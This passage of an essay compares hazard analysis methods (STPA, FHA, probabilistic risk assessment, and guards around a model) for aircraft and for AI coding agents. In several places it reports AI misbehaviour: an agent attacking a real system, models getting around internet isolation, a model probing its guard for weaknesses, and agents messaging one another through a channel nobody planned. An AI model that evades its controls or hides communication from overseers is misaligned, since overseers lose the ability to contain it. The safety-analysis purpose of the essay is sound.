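Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands, and what feedback comes back. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a program, and it acts on its own picture of the situation, which may be wrong. For every command, the analysts ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally they write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might do the unsafe thing. Here is one line of reasoning for an automatic brake and one for a coding agent, both of them illustrations:

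| Step | Automatic wheel brake | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | People die or suffer injuries | An outside organisation loses control of its data |
| Hazard | The aircraft cannot stop on the remaining runway | The agent can reach systems outside its task |
| Control structure | The crew arm the brake, a computer commands it, and sensors report wheel speed | A tester sets a task, the agent runs commands, and the results come back as text |
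| Unsafe control action | The computer does not command braking after touchdown | The agent attacks a real system |
| Loss scenario | The wheels skid on water, so the computer does not detect the landing | The tester has told the agent that it has no internet access, and nobody has checked |

The right-hand column follows Anthropic's 2026 incidents, so it is no evidence that an analyst would have predicted them.

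STPA would probably have helped with MCAS, the software on the Boeing 737 MAX. An analyst would have asked when a nose-down command is unsafe, and an obvious answer is when the nose is not too high. Asking why MCAS might give the command anyway leads quickly to a wrong reading from its only sensor. The analyst can ask this without first rating the condition as catastrophic. Boeing rated the failure as "major", so nobody had to analyse it more rigorously.

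### The wheel brakes analysed again

Fleming and colleagues used STPA for the rival analysis of the wheel brakes. Leveson and colleagues at MIT had published a comparison of the two methods on the same example in 2014. Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues (2016), in *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft*, list the main differences that the MIT group found:

| | ARP4761 | STPA |
|---|---|---|
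| Safety requirements | Mostly probabilities, with some on development rigour and independence | What the design must do to prevent each hazard, including hazards without a failure |
| Protection | Mainly redundancy and monitors | Any safe design, including one that removes the hazard |
| Crew | Outside the system, as a safeguard against physical failures | Part of the system, and a possible cause of hazards |
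| Software | Outside the failure calculations; developers follow a more rigorous process for critical software | Analysed like any other part |

The MIT group concluded that STPA identified hazards that the ARP4761 process omitted, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. They thought engineers would still need the existing standards to verify that software and hardware met the requirements.

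An STPA loss scenario can also show that the brakes need a second source of pressure, but it doesn't set a limit, such as 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, from which the brake designers can work out how reliable that source must be. STPA doesn't produce a development assurance level either, so a developer using aviation's draft machine learning standard would still need an FHA.

Much of the MIT criticism applies to the stages after the FHA. "Loss of all wheel braking" is the same failure condition whether a pipe bursts or correctly working software withholds the command. Engineers can easily miss the software cause later, when they draw fault trees and look for parts that fail. The criticism about the crew applies to the FHA itself, although the FAA's 2024 guidance partly addresses it by having analysts consider pilots who respond late or not at all.

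Fabre (2014) posted the MIT conclusion to a mailing list for safety engineers, in a message headed *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, and expected controversy. Squair (2014) replied that the MIT group had compared STPA with a worked example that other researchers had criticised in 1999, and that he thought illustrated the standard poorly. But he agreed that ARP4761 concentrates on failure. Ladkin (2014) replied that redoing a worked example was normal, but warned against generalising too far from one.

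Ladkin still agreed with the main complaint. Many papers redo an example with an improved technique. He noted that people often dismiss them by saying any doctoral student could do that, but he thought it more reasonable to conclude from their number that the traditional methods miss things. In 2005 a Malaysian Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up and down without a command because of an error in how its software started up, and he argued that the usual techniques could never have found the error. He thought engineers could do much better by adding checks to the methods they already used, without learning a new theory.

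Abrecht and colleagues, who include Leveson, made a comparison that avoids Squair's objection. They applied STPA to the warning system of a Black Hawk helicopter, which another team had already analysed with traditional methods. They found every cause of hazards that the other team had found, and also identified design flaws, human behaviour and interactions between components as causes. They only had the resources to cover warnings for the electrical and flight-control systems.

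Aviation authorities have since tried the method. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes an FAA-sponsored project with about 20 FAA specialists and others from EASA, NASA, Brazil's regulator and the International Civil Aviation Organization. The participants applied STPA to real systems without knowing which weaknesses had appeared in service. They found real flaws that professional teams using current methods had missed, and they recommended adding STPA to safety assessments.

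Most participants also believed that STPA would catch the 737 MAX problems more reliably than current practice, but this is weaker evidence because they already knew what had gone wrong. Thomas is also one of the method's developers, and the findings come largely from surveys of participants. Nobody used STPA on a full certification project, and Thomas and Van Houdt say a team typically needs an experienced facilitator to succeed.

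### Three AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three systems that use quite different kinds of AI:

| System | Kind of model | Who acts on the output | Examples of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of sepsis in premature babies | Linear regression | A clinician | A baby's life; patient privacy |
| Insulin dosing for people with diabetes | Reinforcement learning | The system itself | A patient's life; comfort and autonomy |
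| Pictures for video storyboards | Text-to-image | An artist | Creativity; diversity; reputation |

The sepsis warning illustrates what STPA adds. Even if an audit of the model alone found acceptable accuracy, a baby could die because a doctor misunderstood an alert or trusted it too much. The analysts found this hazard by considering the data, the model and the doctor together.

They also found that a component's role can change. A software warning is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but it is effectively a command if the hospital requires them to act on it.

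The text-to-image system is closest to a frontier model, because people can use it for almost anything. Rismani and colleagues first had to decide what counted as the system. They considered "use of the demo" too vague, since nobody could tell whether a given hazard was controllable within it. They instead defined the system as making and publishing one kind of output, such as a storyboard. They had to choose a specific use like this before an analyst could examine the artist's prompts, the platform's filters and the decision to publish.

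Their instructions for finding hazards also rely on something like a function. Analysts are to consider each loss together with the "overall objective" of the chosen system. For a team preparing data, the objective is to create a training dataset, so if the loss is a loss of privacy, the hazard is that the dataset is not anonymised. The step works well because the team has a clear objective, even if the finished model doesn't.

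Rismani and colleagues drew many of the boundaries in their analysis around the people who collect data, train models and set filters. This could work for a frontier model too, because its developer can state exactly what an evaluation team or a filter is for. However, the people they interviewed who build AI systems said they had limited insight into and control over what the models learned.

All three cases, none of which involved an agent, included hazards that arise when safeguards don't keep up with retraining, updates or wider use. Rismani and colleagues add these hazards to STPA as a separate class of loss scenario, and they advise analysts to treat a new ability as a possible new command. Analysts who followed this advice would reopen the analysis when a coding model starts writing exploits, but only after a test had revealed the ability.

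### Starting from what the model has

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the model. It adapts a method that nuclear engineers use to estimate how likely each sequence of events is to damage a reactor core. The engineers can combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, but a neural network has no such parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a model may also fail in ways its designers never considered.

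In place of parts, assessors examine "aspects" of the system, in what Wisakanto and colleagues call aspect-oriented hazard analysis. They use the aspects, along with the areas of society that a harm might affect, as an index to possible hazards. For a coding model, the entries might include these:

| Category | What it covers | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the model can do | Write exploits |
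| Domain knowledge | What it knows about | Hospital software |
| Affordances | What its tools and surroundings let it do | Run commands on the internet |
| Impact domains | Where the harm would fall | Health care |

The four entries together suggest the hazard of an attacker using the model to shut down a hospital's computers. Assessors then trace the pathway forwards, by asking what someone could do with an exploit, and backwards from patient deaths, by asking what would have to happen first and which aspects of the model would contribute.

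They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is too little history for exact figures. They split a complicated scenario into steps, compare each step with reference examples, and write down their evidence and assumptions. For the hospital attack over one year, with invented numbers, the estimates might be:

- An attacker gets past the safeguards and obtains a working exploit: 0.1 to 1.
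- If so, the attack shuts down a hospital's computers: 0.1 to 1.
- If so, patients die: 0.01 to 0.1.

Multiplying the lower ends gives 10⁻⁴, and multiplying the upper ends gives 10⁻¹. If such an attack would kill between 1 and 10 people, the expected number of deaths is between 0.0001 and 1 a year. The result goes into a report card that combines the estimates for all the risks assessed.

Each step looked fairly precise, but the combined probability spans a factor of 1,000. The FAA's limits for hazardous and catastrophic conditions differ by a factor of only 100, so an estimate this wide could not show which limit a system meets. It could still help a developer set priorities. A hazard with a probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ would clearly be less likely than this one, and better exploit tests might narrow the first range considerably.

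An analysis that starts from aspects rather than functions can include a model's knowledge whether or not the developer wanted it. If a coding model has knowledge of virology, for example, virology belongs on the list. Developers still have to use tests or forecasts to find out what knowledge the model has, and the list can quickly become unmanageable. With 20 entries in each of four categories, there would be 160,000 combinations. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors sample related hazards, which makes the work feasible, but the assessors can miss some.

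### Trusting the model less

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want to rely on the model as little as possible. They argue that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence in a critical system, and that engineers also need a thorough understanding of how it works, which nobody has for a neural network. They therefore recommend surrounding the model with simpler systems, called guards, that can block or correct it. Engineers can build and verify some of these guards conventionally.

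One example is a self-driving car. The main AI may identify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A simpler emergency system, which detects only that something is in the way, will brake. Suppose the main AI makes a dangerous mistake in 1 trip out of 1,000, and the emergency system fails to stop the car 1 time in 10,000. If the failures are independent, an accident happens in about 1 trip out of 10 million. Engineers then have to show only that the AI's error rate is below 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 representative trips without a dangerous mistake.

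It is difficult to give a guard reliable information about what is happening. If it uses the AI's model of the road, it will repeat the AI's mistakes, but if it uses only simple sensors, it may brake too often. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having several guards, each for a narrow situation such as heavy traffic, and another verified component to choose between them.

This approach suits a coding agent fairly well. A network limit can stop the agent from reaching outside systems, whatever it was trying to do. Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that when a conventional tool can verify a design or program, it doesn't matter how an AI produced it. An infusion pump maker could use such a tool on code an agent wrote, provided someone had stated precisely what the pump should do.

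Bloomfield and Rushby also recognise that hazards are easier to analyse and guard against when a system has a specific job. Engineers can predict the hazards of a medical advice system from its function and setting, and can block requests about chemical weapons because the system has no need to answer them. The hazards of a general-purpose model depend on how people use it, so any built-in protection has to be equally general. For such models, they put more weight on resilience, the ability to recover from failures and learn from them. That works for failures people can tolerate, but they do not think it is enough when the harm is irreversible.

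The multiplication in the car example may also be invalid for a coding model, because it assumes that the emergency system is no more likely to fail when the AI is wrong. A model that can write exploits may look for weaknesses in its guard. In July, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. Improving the model can therefore make an unchanged guard less reliable.

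### How much the analysts miss

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found, and many more. An analysis that finds more than the older methods can still be far from complete. Ladkin recalls that in 2010 Daniel Jackson modelled an example from Leveson's book in the language Alloy and found things that STPA had missed. A member of Ladkin's group then used another method and found things that Jackson seemed to have missed.

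Analysts using the same method can also disagree. Ladkin lists several authors who redrew a well-known textbook fault tree for a pressure vessel, and he considers his own group's version more complete than the others. Analysts will probably disagree much more about a language model than about a pressure vessel.

Ladkin complained that the older methods gave engineers no reliable way to check whether an analysis was complete. STPA's developers have been working on the same problem. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a fixed structure for loss scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. This should help them notice a missing cause for a command in the diagram, but it is less likely to help them notice that a command was left out of the diagram.

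One researcher did the analyses in the three AI case studies and the co-authors reviewed them, so the studies don't show how much independent analysts would agree. Rismani and colleagues say that the analyst's values and assumptions affect the result. They suggest that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists.

Such a comparison could also give a rough estimate of how many hazards everyone had missed, by a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose one analyst finds 30 hazards, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second analyst found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If the second analyst's 24 hazards are also 60% of all the hazards, there are about 40 in total. The two lists contain 36 different hazards, so about 4 are missing. The estimate would be too low if both analysts tended to miss the same hazards.

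### Where the function comes back

In an FHA, analysts use the list of functions to decide what counts as going wrong and where to look for it. They can decide what counts as going wrong from a list of losses instead, because a loss is bad whatever the model was for. This list can be short. Rismani and colleagues recommend four to six losses, and no more than ten.

This matters in the case of the man who asks a coding agent for a program to spy on his wife. The FHA had no row for this case until refusal became a function. An STPA analyst who had listed the privacy of people who never use the product could write down the hazard immediately. The analyst would also find that the harm is hard to prevent because the agent gets no feedback on whether the wife has agreed. The program would pass a conventional check against its specification, because it does exactly what the husband asked for.

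Deciding which contexts to examine is harder. In STPA, an analyst has to specify the context in which a command is unsafe. A brake command has only a few important contexts, such as landing, takeoff before V1 and takeoff after it. For the command "supply a program", the contexts include everything anyone might do with a program. An analyst could write "when the program harms someone", but that only restates the loss. The analyst therefore still faces an open-ended list of uses, now as contexts instead of entries in the function column. In the text-to-image study, the researchers dealt with this by drawing a narrow boundary. Wisakanto and colleagues start by listing what the model can do instead of its uses, but their assessors still need particular uses to estimate how likely a harm is.

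A guard can sometimes be designed without a list of uses. The designer of a guard for a live database needs to know which data are live, but not why an agent would delete them. There is no such simple rule for a guard against harmful programs.

The messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another are a harder test for STPA. An STPA diagram shows the paths of command and feedback that the analysts know about, and the agents found one that nobody had planned. Analysts would have had a fair chance of finding it if they had asked what each agent could write and which other agents could read it, but nothing in the FHA table would have prompted that question. One agent also took over part of a controller's role when it gave another a go-ahead and a deadline. Rismani and colleagues allow for roles to change in this way, but someone would still have had to think of drawing one agent in charge of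 another.

STPA can also help analysts identify missing functions, according to participants in the FAA-sponsored project. One recommendation was to use it before engineers divide the functions among an aircraft's systems. A developer could use STPA in the same way before training a coding agent. Starting from the loss of an outside organisation's data, analysts would find that someone has to confirm the isolation before every test. They could then assess "confirm the isolation" as a function of the testing staff in an ordinary FHA.
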